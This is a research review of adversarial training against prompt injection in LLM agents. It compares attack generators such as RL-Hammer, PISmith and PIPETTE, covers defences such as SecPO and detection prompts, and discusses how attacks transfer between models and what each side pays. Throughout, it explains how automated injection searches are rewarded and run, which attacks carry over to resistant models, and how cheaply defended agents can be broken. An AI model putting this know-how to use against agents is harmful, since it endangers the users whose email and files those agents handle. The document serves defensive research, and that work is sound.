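The evidence is weaker than "three out of four" makes it sound, because only the first row shows a large gap. The other rows differ by one or two tasks. The large gap is 19 tasks against 11, and *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) calls the test small. If the two results came from independent samples, a gap of at least eight tasks would occur by chance about one time in ten. Both models faced the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could give a clearer answer, but the published figures are totals.

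Chance also affects the earlier step of generating the attacks. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* reports that RL-Hammer can settle on different strategies with different random seeds. The study has one collection of attacks per generator and model, so a second run might have produced a noticeably better or worse collection.

It also isn't clear that reinforcement learning protected Llama at all. Without a defence, Genetic succeeded on 17.5% of these tasks and TAP on 7.5%. After the training, Llama's worst-case rates were 25.0% and 27.5%. Those figures may come from ChatInject, but the paper gives no undefended ChatInject rate on the 40 tasks to compare them with. As in the RETA tests, the 40 tasks are also unusually easy to attack, because static attacks had already succeeded on them against an undefended model, here Qwen3-4B.

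The study is therefore weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are worse training material than RL-Hammer's, but better evidence against the idea that more attacks alone give more protection. On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many tasks and supplied two-thirds more attacks. If protection grew with the number of attacks, PISmith's should have protected clearly better in both comparisons, but they did worse by eight tasks in one and better by one task in the other.

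The size of the collection might also matter little because training uses a limited number of attacks. PIPETTE's own reinforcement learning runs for 200 steps of 12 tasks, a quarter of them clean, so it uses about 1,800 attacks. If the comparison runs had the same settings, training on PISmith's collection left most of its 7,132 injections unused. With these settings, enlarging a collection beyond about 1,800 attacks changes the mixture used in training but not the number.

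### Why a generator repeats itself

He and colleagues partly attribute the result to mode collapse, in which a generator converges on a narrow set of outputs. Once the generator finds a strategy that works, it rewords it for task after task. Their earlier paper on RETA found that adding generated attacks to the training data could make a model more vulnerable to an unseen attack.

The way these generators learn makes this likely. Both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the generator writes a group of candidate injections for one task and each gets a reward *r* of 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The training signal for candidate *i* is its advantage over the group:

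$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average of the group's rewards and σ<sub>r</sub> is their standard deviation. If two candidates out of 16 work, each has an advantage of about 2.6, and each failure has about −0.4. Training makes the two successes more likely and the failures less likely. A success that repeats an old strategy gets the same advantage as one that uses a new strategy, and the old strategy is much more likely to come up again.

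One reliable attack is enough to show that a defence is broken, but a defender needs to know about all the others too. Yin and colleagues added a bonus for randomness in the generator's choice of tokens, because without it the generator got stuck before finding any attack that worked well. But the bonus shrinks as more attacks succeed, which is when a defender would want the generator to keep searching.

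RL-Hammer's developers tried rewarding variety directly. Without such a reward, an LLM judge gave the generated injections a similarity score of 0.96. When the developers included the judge's score in the reward, similarity fell to 0.00, and the attacks still succeeded 98% of the time. Rewards based on shared words or on embeddings also improved the corresponding scores. But when the developers read the injections, they found that the generator had improved its scores by changing wording and letter case, or by adding irrelevant text, while still using one underlying strategy.

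Experiments on jailbreaks point to the same cause. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs and measured how far apart the attacks on each topic were in embedding space. After 24 updates, the spread had fallen to 61–63% of its starting level, while the median success rate in training had risen from about 4% to 40%.

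The attacks may narrow because the defender learns to block more and more strategies until few are left. Tava's follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), tested this by freezing the defender. The attacks still narrowed, and did so sooner. By the twelfth update they retained 50% of their original spread, compared with 89% when the defender was also learning. Each setup was run only once, and all three earlier runs with a learning defender had dropped below 75% by that point, so part of the difference may be luck. Still, freezing the defender clearly doesn't prevent the narrowing, and PISmith and RL-Hammer both attacked frozen models in the PIPETTE study.

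RL-Hammer's results show that embedding distance is a poor measure of strategy, so we can't tell from Tava's figures how many strategies were lost. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which describes a different system for finding injections, does count strategies. Two of its seven accounted for about 80% of the stored examples. The paper interprets this as a sign that these two work on many different models, while several others work on only one. A lopsided collection can therefore reflect which attacks are most useful, as well as a failure to look for others.

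### Measuring coverage of strategies

To test their explanation, He and colleagues needed to count strategies instead of wordings. They adapted a measure from earlier work on jailbreaks. An LLM reads each successful injection and writes a short explanation of how it redirects the agent, leaving out details of the task such as names and account numbers. An embedding model turns each explanation into a vector, and a method called dictionary learning looks for a small set of shared components:

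$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1,1}$$

The columns of *X* are the explanation vectors. *D* is the dictionary, whose 32 columns each stand for a strategy, and Γ records how much of each strategy an injection uses. The first term penalises a dictionary that reconstructs the explanations badly. The second penalises using many strategies to explain one injection, and α sets the balance between them. A thousand rewordings of one strategy should need only one column.

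To score a new injection, the program finds the few dictionary strategies that best reconstruct its explanation. Another LLM then grades from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the way the injection works, and the program converts the grade to a 0-to-1 scale. Partial coverage scores low. If the dictionary accounts for just under three-quarters of a strategy, the grade is at most 2, which becomes 0.25.

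The researchers built a dictionary from each generator's successes up to a given point and scored it on ChatInject attacks, which the generators had never seen. RL-Hammer's scores levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama. PISmith's scores stopped improving after the first 50 steps and in places got worse. Thousands of later successes did little to help explain the ChatInject attacks.

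This fits the mode collapse explanation, but the measure has problems. A growing collection can't lose strategies it already contains, so any decline must come from the way the dictionary is built. He and colleagues suggest that repeated strategies crowd out the rarer ones. They haven't checked the LLM grader against human judgements. They also measured coverage only on ChatInject, although they tested the models with TAP and Genetic too, which search more freely. They don't claim that low coverage is the only cause of the weaker defence.

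Other papers support the distinction between new wording and new strategies. *TRACER* (2026) trained a model against indirect injections and found that the protection extended to unseen paraphrases. The paper claims protection only against known families of attack, because the training and test sets shared those families by design, and stronger adaptive attacks still got through.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested whether protection carries over between different kinds of attack on models that score text. Training against attacks that swap words or tokens did not reliably help against inserted content. In reward models, which score the answers of other LLMs, training on inserted content did help against the swaps. Developers therefore can't assume that training against one kind of attack will protect against another.

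### Rewarding new strategies

PIPETTE addresses this by rewarding its generator for coverage as well as success. A successful injection gets an added coverage reward of one minus its score against the current dictionary, so a familiar strategy gets almost none, however it is worded. Failed injections get no coverage reward, so the generator isn't rewarded for original gibberish. The program rebuilds the dictionary every 25 steps and keeps the old entries, so the generator can't keep collecting the coverage reward for one strategy or collect it again by returning to an earlier one.

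With this reward, the coverage score on ChatInject reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama. He and colleagues then used the new collection for the same ordinary retraining as before. On Qwen3-4B, the worst-case ASR was 20.0% with reinforcement learning and 2.5% with fine-tuning; on Llama, it was 10.0% and 5.0% respectively. These were the lowest figures in all four settings, mostly by wider gaps than those between RL-Hammer and PISmith. For example, the attacks succeeded on four tasks instead of 10 or 11 for Llama with reinforcement learning.

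PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, with 8,299 injections for Qwen3-4B and 2,112 for Llama, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of size from that of coverage. The Llama results come closest to separating them, because PIPETTE's collection for that model was only 18% larger than PISmith's, and the worst-case ASR after reinforcement learning still fell from 27.5% to 10.0%. Adding 329 more attacks of the same kind seems unlikely to have produced that drop.

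Task variety is a more serious alternative explanation. PIPETTE's generator trained on 12 tasks per step, while the other two trained on four. It broke 41.07% of the tasks on Llama, about 1.5 times as many as PISmith, so the defender may have benefited from seeing attacks in more situations. The Qwen3-4B results suggest that this is not the full explanation, because PISmith broke twice as many tasks there as RL-Hammer but its attacks gave no more protection. A cleaner test would cut all three attack collections to the same size and the same tasks before retraining.

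*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) reports a cleaner test of this kind for jailbreaks. The researchers generated 1,000 candidate attacks for each harmful behaviour and ranked them by how likely they were to draw out the harmful response.

| Training attacks per behaviour | Robustness |
|---|---|
| The 16 worst | 39% |
| The single best | 46% |
| The 16 best | 78% |

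Training on one good attack gave more protection than training on 16 poor ones, but training on 16 good ones gave much more still, so quantity does help if the attacks are useful. The poor attacks in this experiment failed even against an undefended model, whereas every injection in the PIPETTE study had worked at least once. Attacks seem to need to succeed against the undefended model to be useful for training, but the model won't necessarily learn anything new from another thousand that do.

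*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reached a similar view after training a jailbreak attacker and a defender together. The attacker collapsed onto a few ways of framing its requests, which the paper suggests may be why the defender did badly on other jailbreaks. Encouraging randomness in the choice of tokens improved variety only slightly. The paper concludes that the attacker probably needs a signal about strategies, which PIPETTE is designed to supply.

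### What retraining costs the user

He and colleagues also ran every retrained model on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without any attack. The table shows the share each model completed.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.86% | 40.21% |
| RL-Hammer's attacks, reinforcement learning | 54.64% | 29.90% |
| RL-Hammer's attacks, fine-tuning | 49.48% | 15.46% |
| PISmith's attacks, reinforcement learning | 60.82% | 25.77% |
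| PISmith's attacks, fine-tuning | 53.61% | 16.49% |
| PIPETTE's attacks, reinforcement learning | 59.79% | 35.05% |
| PIPETTE's attacks, fine-tuning | 58.76% | 29.90% |
| PIPETTE's attacks, full method | 64.95% | 41.24% |

In the worst case, fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's attacks cut the number of tasks Llama completed from 39 to 15, out of 97. An agent that can finish so few ordinary tasks will probably also fail at many of the tasks an attacker gives it, so the earlier ASR figures may overstate how well the fine-tuned Llama models resist attacks.

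Fine-tuning can do this damage because it shows the model a recorded sequence of correct actions but gives no feedback once the model departs from it. If the model begins to halt or refuse whenever a document contains something phrased as a command, as many harmless emails do, the training does not correct it.

Reinforcement learning gives feedback on the model's own actions, and it usually preserved more utility. But the reward is a single number for the whole attempt. An agent that ignores the injection but stops halfway through the task gets zero, and so does an agent that sends the attacker the user's files. The score doesn't identify which actions to change.

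Training on PIPETTE's attacks reduced Llama's utility less than training on the other collections, even when the retraining method was the same. It isn't clear why. PIPETTE's full method also changes the retraining. As in RETA, part of the model's reward is for writing out its reasoning before it acts. This reasoning has to cover whether the latest tool output contains any attempt to redirect the model, and whether each planned action serves what the user asked for.

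The other change gives feedback on individual tokens. During training, the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The program can therefore take each token *y<sub>j</sub>* of the model's response and ask how likely the same model would have been to write it under two different hints:

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^{+},y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^{-},y_{<j})}$$

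*H′* is the conversation so far, including the injection, and *y*<sub>&lt;j</sub> is the response up to that token. The hint *z*<sup>+</sup> is an instruction to ignore the injection, and *z*<sup>−</sup> is an instruction to obey it. A token with a probability of 0.6 under the first hint and 0.1 under the second gets a value of about 1.8, so training tends to make it more likely. Swapping the probabilities would give about −1.8. An agent that resists the injection and then stops too early can now get credit for resisting. The hints exist only during training, so the finished model has to resist injections without them.

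With the full method, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before any training, while two larger ones, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-OSS-20B, each completed one fewer. The method therefore avoided the loss, but the differences are too small to show that it made the models better. The token-level reward seems to matter most for ordinary work. Qwen3-4B completed 58 tasks with reinforcement learning alone, 59 after adding the written checks, and 63 after adding the token-level reward. The checks helped more under attack, raising the share of user tasks completed during ChatInject from 45.48% to 56.90%.

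### The full method under adaptive attack

He and colleagues ran TAP and Genetic against the full method on three models, using the same 40 tasks. For comparison, they included Meta-SecAlign on Llama and SecOPD on Qwen3.6-27B. SecOPD trains a model to respond to an injected input as a teacher model responds to the clean version.

| Model and attack | No added defence | Earlier trained defence | PIPETTE |
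|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 7.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Genetic | 17.5% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 40.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Genetic | 70.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TAP | 50.0% | – | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Genetic | 92.5% | – | 10.0% |

The Llama results are weak evidence, because the undefended model lost only seven tasks to the stronger search. The results for the other two models are more convincing. Genetic broke 37 of the 40 tasks on GPT-OSS-20B before training and four afterwards, a drop far too large to be chance. Training also somewhat reduced usefulness under attack. Qwen3.6-27B completed 97.5% of the user's tasks while under attack before training, and afterwards completed 87.5% against TAP and 90.0% against Genetic.

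These results are for the full method, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from varied attacks and how much from the new retraining. The ordinary fine-tuning results suggest that a good share of it comes from the attacks. On Llama, fine-tuning on PIPETTE's collection had already reduced the worst-case ASR to 5.0%, and the full method mainly restored the utility lost in that fine-tuning. The table also leaves out Qwen3-4B, the model whose 20-point gap motivated the work.

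The attacker in these tests was fairly weak. It used a 4-billion-parameter LLM to write injections and stopped after about 250 attempts. Its instructions left out PIPETTE's two checks, so it could learn about them only from failed attempts. The researchers accept that a better-equipped attacker would probably do better.

PIPETTE also generates its attacks only once, against the undefended model, so it can't find weaknesses that appear only after training. The resulting collection is varied but fixed, and Liu and colleagues' essay detector did worse when trained on a fixed set. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work and warn that a second round could be hard to start, because a generator facing the hardened model might succeed too rarely to learn anything.

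## Whether protection carries over from one LLM to another

PIPETTE generates its attacks against the same model it trains. Many developers would prefer to skip generating attacks, because they use several models, switch whenever a provider releases a new one, or can't afford the search. Papers on adversarial training often report that a method works across LLMs. This can mean that the procedure works when rerun on another model, that a finished defence works when copied unchanged, or that attacks optimised against one model are useful for training another.

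### Running the procedure again on each model

Liu and colleagues ran AEGIS from the start on four more LLMs, for four rounds instead of eight. The table also includes results for GPT-4.1-mini, their default model, after four rounds.

| Model | TPR before training | TPR after 4 rounds | TNR after 4 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
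| Gemini-2.0-flash | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

Training raised the true positive rate on every model. Three of the four new models detected more student injections than GPT-4.1-mini, but they also flagged more clean essays. In a class of 1,000 where 100 students cheat, the Gemini-2.5-flash-lite detector would flag 89 cheats and 171 honest students, compared with 78 cheats and 99 honest students for GPT-4.1-mini.

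Gemini-2.5-flash-lite made almost all of its gains in the first round, reaching a TPR of 0.85 and a TNR of 0.86. The next three rounds raised the TPR by 0.04 but lowered the TNR by 0.05, so AEGIS's defence score, the average of the two, didn't improve. The score kept rising on the other three models.

GPT-4.1-nano is the clear failure, since it would miss about 94 of the 143 injected essays. It may have been bad at writing detection prompts, but that can't be the only problem, because it did even worse with prompts written by GPT-4.1-mini. A detection prompt can only draw on abilities the model already has. Liu and colleagues don't report how the human-written prompt performs on these four models, so it's unclear whether AEGIS beats it on any of them.

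The evidence is stronger for defences that train the model's weights. He et al. ran PIPETTE on four models from three families, with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and generated new attacks for each. They tested three of the models against adaptive attacks, which succeeded at most 10% of the time. The average success rate of static attacks on AgentDojo fell from 17.71% to 0.48% on Qwen3.6-27B and from 47.29% to 2.24% on GPT-OSS-20B.

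GPT-OSS-20B had the highest attack success rates after training, but it also had the highest before training. He et al. warn that a difference between two trained models may reflect how vulnerable they were to begin with, so the fair comparison is between the same model before and after training. In that comparison, the training made all four models less vulnerable.

### Copying a finished detection prompt

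Liu and colleagues also tested the detection prompts that AEGIS had trained on GPT-4.1-mini on three other models, without changing the prompts. The table shows the TPR on the student essays.

| Model using the prompt | Before training | After 4 rounds | After 8 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini (source) | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
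| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The paper's appendix describes this as "strong transferability". That description fits Gemini-2.5-flash, which missed only about three of the 143 injected essays, but not Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, which missed about 87, or GPT-4.1-nano, which missed about 122. The main text is more accurate because it notes that the weaker models ended with lower rates.

Gemini-2.5-flash also had a much higher baseline, flagging 62% of the injected essays with the untrained prompt. A large part of its 0.98 TPR therefore comes from the model and not from AEGIS. The prompt trained on GPT-4.1-mini added 0.36 to Gemini-2.5-flash's TPR, nearly the same as the 0.35 it added on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite.

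Some protection did carry over. All three models had a higher TPR after eight rounds than after four, although AEGIS used only GPT-4.1-mini in those rounds. On Gemini-2.5-flash-lite, the TPR nearly doubled while the TNR stayed at 1.00, so the model detected more attacks with the later prompts without flagging more harmless inputs.

Rerunning the procedure still worked far better than copying the prompt. After four rounds, the prompt trained on Gemini-2.5-flash-lite caught 89% of the injected essays, while the copied prompt caught 21%. The model can evidently detect these injections, but it needs different wording to do so. The copied prompt also made the model less likely to flag any essay, which accounts for some of the gap. Even so, the average of TPR and TNR was 0.85 for the model's own prompt and about 0.61 for the copied one.

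The best result in the table, a TPR of 0.98 for Gemini, is also hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues label the column "Gemini-2.5-flash" in their TPR table but "Gemini-2.0-flash" in the matching TNR table. If this is a labelling mistake, the detector using the copied prompt let through 92% of clean essays after eight rounds, but only 51% after two rounds and 54% after three. If the tables cover different models, the paper gives no TNR for Gemini-2.5-flash, and the TPR of 0.98 could come from a detector that flags nearly every essay.

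A university that switches to another LLM therefore can't assume that its detection prompt still works. It would have to test the prompt again on both injected and clean essays, and preferably retrain it. Retraining doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the university can do it even on a model it only rents. RPO, the jailbreak defence that Nasr and colleagues broke, does require that access, so its developers optimised it on open models and copied the result to closed ones.

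### Training one model on attacks made for another

A developer can't copy trained weights into a different model as they could a prompt, but they can reuse the attacks, which are the compute-intensive part to produce. SecPO's full procedure searched for new injections against Llama-3.1-8B before every update. Chen and colleagues saved the injection chosen for each of the 19,157 examples and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B, which comes from another developer and has over three times as many parameters.

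Only the injections came from the Llama run. Qwen3.6-27B had already written the good and bad answers itself, and the researchers used dataset numbers to match each injection to its answers. Training took seven hours on eight GPUs.

They tested the result on SEP, with the same three adaptive attacks as before.

| Measure | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign (templates, DPO) | Stored attacks, DPO | Stored attacks, SecPO loss |
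|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static ASR | 98.9% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Genetic, ASR@800 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| TAP, ASR@800 | 100.0% | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| PISmith, ASR@10 | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| Mean benign utility, six benchmarks | 88.9% | 88.4% | 88.5% | 89.1% |

The last column is close to Llama-3.1-8B's results with attacks made for it (12.3%, 12.2% and 7.0%). This suggests that reusing old attacks reduced protection only slightly. But the two models may not be equally easy to defend, and Chen and colleagues never ran the full search against Qwen3.6-27B, so nobody knows how much better fresh attacks would have been.

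The stored attacks also account for only part of the improvement. With the DPO loss unchanged, training on them cut the average success rate of the three adaptive attacks from 92.6% to 38.0%, and switching to the SecPO loss cut it to 9.2%. Against Genetic, the stored attacks helped Qwen3.6-27B much less than fresh attacks had helped Llama-3.1-8B, where the success rate fell from 89.1% to 29.2%. This would be expected if attacks lose some of their value on a new model. However, PISmith's success rate fell further on Qwen3.6-27B than on Llama-3.1-8B, which is evidence against that explanation.

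A second experiment better isolates the effect of the attacks. SecOPD, the teacher-based method that He and colleagues compared with PIPETTE, has its own training set with simpler injections. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD twice, once on that set and once on a copy in which only the injections differed.

With the stored attacks, Genetic's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%. On DTaP, which contains fixed injections in agent tasks, the rate fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. The model's scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed. Since nothing else was different, this is good evidence that attacks optimised against one model can be useful for training another.

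Chen and colleagues write that developers can reuse the collection to fine-tune any LLM, but every result they report comes from one pair of models, with attacks made for Llama-3.1-8B and used on Qwen3.6-27B.

Training on SecPO's fixed collection succeeded, even though AEGIS's defender overfitted when Liu and colleagues trained it on a fixed set of attacks. The variety in SecPO's collection may explain the difference. It has a separate injection for each of its thousands of tasks, and the search produced them against every stage of the Llama model's training, from easily fooled to fairly resistant. An LLM also wrote them in ordinary language, so they probably depend less on the quirks of one model than strings of random-looking tokens would.

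### From ordinary instructions to agent tasks

The Qwen3.6-27B experiment also involved a second kind of transfer, from single requests to agent tasks. The training data contained only single requests with some accompanying text, such as a programming question. The table shows how the model performed as an agent.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, static ASR | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0% |
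| AgentDojo, Genetic ASR@800 | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| AgentDyn, static ASR | 22.0% | 4.8% | 0% |
| DTaP, ASR | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| DTaP, user's task completed under attack | 65.8% | 70.0% | 74.5% |
| AgentDyn, benign utility | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| AgentDojo, benign utility | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |

In the adaptive test, the search succeeded against Meta-SecAlign in 63 cases and against SecPO in seven. The test covered only 80 cases, but the difference is far too large to be chance. Successful attacks cost an average of $34.90 each against SecPO and $5.92 against Meta-SecAlign. In the AgentDojo tests, all three models had the user's request repeated after the untrusted text, so those figures don't show how well SecPO would do without that extra defence.

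DTaP is a broader test, with 1,838 cases. Chen and colleagues looked separately at 481 cases in which the injection tried to change something central to the user's own task, such as the diagnosis when the user had asked for one. These should be hard for a model that has only learned to ignore unrelated requests. SecPO's attack success rate on them was 12.3%, higher than its overall rate but much lower than Meta-SecAlign's 55.1%. In 123 cases with several injections, four attacks succeeded against SecPO and 41 against Meta-SecAlign.

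A model trained to ignore instructions in data could also become worse at using the data. AgentDyn tests for this with tasks in which the agent has to change its plan after reading a tool's output. In one, the user wants to replace some shoes if their rating is below 4.0, so the agent has to look up the rating first. SecPO completed 43 of these 60 tasks, as many as the undefended model.

SecPO's protection also extended to images, although both SecPO and Meta-SecAlign were trained only on text. Chen and colleagues tested them with an adaptive attack that writes instructions onto a picture and makes up to 1,600 attempts. The attack never succeeded against SecPO, but succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 77% to 100% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal.

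Together, these results suggest that the model learned to treat text marked as untrusted differently, rather than memorising what the training attacks looked like. However, DTaP and AgentDyn used only fixed injections, and the adaptive AgentDojo test used a search method related to the one that generated the training data.

### Whether the attacks themselves transfer

Stored attacks can train a new model only if the two models have some weaknesses in common. Researchers test this by taking attacks that succeeded on one model and running them on another. If *S<sub>A</sub>* is the set of attacks that succeed on model *A*, the transfer rate from *A* to *B* is:

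$$T_{A\to B}=\frac{|S_A\cap S_B|}{|S_A|}$$

The rate at which attacks transfer between two models depends on the direction. Suppose 400 of 1,000 injections work against a weak model and 20 work against a strong one, and all 20 are among the 400. The transfer rate is then 100% from the strong model to the weak one, but only 5% from the weak model to the strong one.

Real models roughly follow this pattern. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), injections that had worked against GPT-5 also worked against other models 82.5% of the time on average, while many that had worked against weaker models failed against the strongest model.

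Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* They took 2,679 injections that had worked in a public competition and ran them on 15 models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the most vulnerable, never succeeded on Opus 4.5.

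A weak model is vulnerable to most attacks, whatever their source, but this only partly explains the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, another resistant model, was vulnerable to 1% of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL and at least 44% of those that had worked on Opus 4.5. The attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 must therefore have been stronger in general. The exact rates are less certain, because there were only 44 attacks from Opus 4.5 and because competitors could adapt an idea that worked on one model for use on others.

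Attacks that rely on a model's internals transfer much less. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG injections on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 pairs of tasks where the original attack had worked. Injections made for a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Versions meant to work across tasks succeeded more often on Qwen3-32B (36.0%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (7.7%). The paper concludes that these attacks mostly work within one model family.

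Transfer can also depend heavily on the task. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr optimised AutoInject attacks on GPT-5-nano and tried them on other models. With one attacker goal across 16 banking tasks, the attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% of the time on Gemini-2.5-flash. On eight cases from a wider range of tasks, the success rate on Gemini-2.5-flash was 55.8%. Both tests are small, but a single transfer rate for a pair of models could be misleading.

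### Why transfer helps both sides

When injections transfer between models, attackers don't need access to their target. A student can practise on any LLM at home without knowing which one the university uses. Practising on a resistant model takes longer but should produce injections that work more widely. In the competition, one group of 63 nearly identical injections covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and worked on nine models.

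The same overlap lets defenders protect several models with one resource-intensive search, but it also makes attack collections risky to publish. Dziemian and colleagues gave each AI company the attacks on its own models and gave the full set to the British and American government AI institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model. Chen and colleagues published their whole collection, which attackers can also try on models not trained against it.

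A model that already resists most injections would probably learn less from attacks made for a weak one. The SecPO attacks came from a small model, but Qwen3.6-27B was easy to attack before training, when even simple templates beat it in 98.9% of cases. Developers of a more resistant model would need attacks that can beat it, and those are the hardest to find, which may limit how far they can take this defence.

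Developers also can't use old attacks to show that a new model is safe. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, report that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then had teams of LLM agents search for new injections and share notes on what worked. When built on the strongest attacker LLMs, these teams still reliably beat models that had seemed robust to the competition's attacks.

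The test was easier for the attacker in some ways. The injected goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so they looked less suspicious, and the researchers switched off Gemini's external safeguards. The result still shows that a model can resist nearly all the attacks carried over from other models while remaining vulnerable to attacks optimised against it directly.

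## Whether larger models and more computing favour the defender

Adversarial training can scale only if defenders have enough computing power for it, and attackers can use more computing power too. Most of the computing in adversarial training goes to finding attacks to train on, while the amount an attacker needs depends on how many targets require a separate search.

### What each side pays

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SecPO in 18 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 288 GPU-hours. Half of the GPUs updated the model while the other half ran it against candidate injections. The total excludes computing on Google's servers, where LLMs wrote and judged about 4.6 million attempts. Reusing the stored attacks to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B took only 56 GPU-hours.

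The search was practical because the program attacked every example in a batch at once, although the 30 rounds for each example had to run in order. A month later, He and colleagues still described searches of this type as impractical for generating thousands of training injections.

In the tests, the attacker had up to 800 attempts per case, over three times the 240 used for each training example. To match the total number of attempts used in training, though, an attacker would need to run full searches on about 5,700 cases. The defender trains the model once to protect everyone who uses it, whereas an attacker who tailors injections must run a new search for each target.

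That advantage shrinks when the same injection works against many users, as with those Shi and colleagues found against Gemini 2.0 for less than $10. The defender may also have to pay for the defence again with each new model. A detection prompt is cheap to train but adds the cost of an LLM call for every document it checks. Training the defence into the model's weights avoids that cost.

Chen and colleagues recorded the cost of each successful search on the 80 AgentDojo cases. An attacker also pays for failed searches, so the last column shows estimated total spending per broken case. The estimate assumes that each failed search used all 800 attempts, at the same average price per attempt as successful searches.

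| Target | Cases broken, out of 80 | Mean cost of a successful search | Estimated spending per broken case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 65 | $0.88 | $7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 63 | $5.92 | $18 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 7 | $34.90 | $1,300 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | $8.64 | $340 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | $2.68 | $6 |

On this estimate, breaking a case takes about 75 times as much computing with SecPO as with Meta-SecAlign. For successful searches alone, the ratio is only 5.9. The estimate is rough, partly because each attempt against SecPO used nearly three times as much computing as one against Meta-SecAlign, and it isn't clear why.

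Attacks also get cheaper as LLMs do. These searches used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write the injections. The version that Chen and colleagues released uses cheaper models and costs less than $200 for all 80 cases, even if every search fails. If it also broke seven cases, each successful attack would cost less than $30, which is little to pay for access to a company's email.

Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give defenders an advantage by making their strongest models refuse to write prompt injections for outsiders. They found that recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models already refuse, but Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still help. Defenders with special access could then train on stronger attacks than outsiders can generate, but only while the models that help outsiders remain weaker than those that refuse.

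### Whether a full search costs too much

Gong and colleagues designed LocalAlign in May 2026 on the assumption that a full search would take too much computing. Ordinary fine-tuning took about 2.5 hours on two H100 GPUs, or about five GPU-hours. They estimated that adding the gradient attack GCG would take 31,928 GPU-hours, and described the increase as "more than four orders of magnitude". The ratio is actually about 6,400, slightly under four orders of magnitude.

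The estimate also assumes a slow attack, working out at 100 GPU-minutes for each of 19,157 examples, the number in SecPO's training set. Chen and colleagues put the fastest gradient attacks at about one GPU-minute per example, which would reduce the total to around 320 GPU-hours. That is close to what SecPO used for its whole run, excluding the calls to Google's models. The faster attacks may be weaker, but a full search seems to need much less computing than Gong and colleagues assumed.

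LocalAlign uses less computing by searching for harder wrong answers instead of better-worded injections. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token answers, so a few templates cover almost none of them. Gong and colleagues wanted wrong answers that the model was already likely to give. In 6,133 examples, answers closer in meaning to the right one tended to be more likely, although the correlation was weak (−0.22).

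The method starts with a model that has already had Meta-SecAlign's training, and needs only one LLM call to write each new injection. To give more weight to the closest pairs of answers, it adjusts the DPO setting β for each example *i*:

$$\beta_i=\beta_0\exp\!\left(\lambda\tanh\frac{\mu_B-m_i}{\sigma_B}\right)$$

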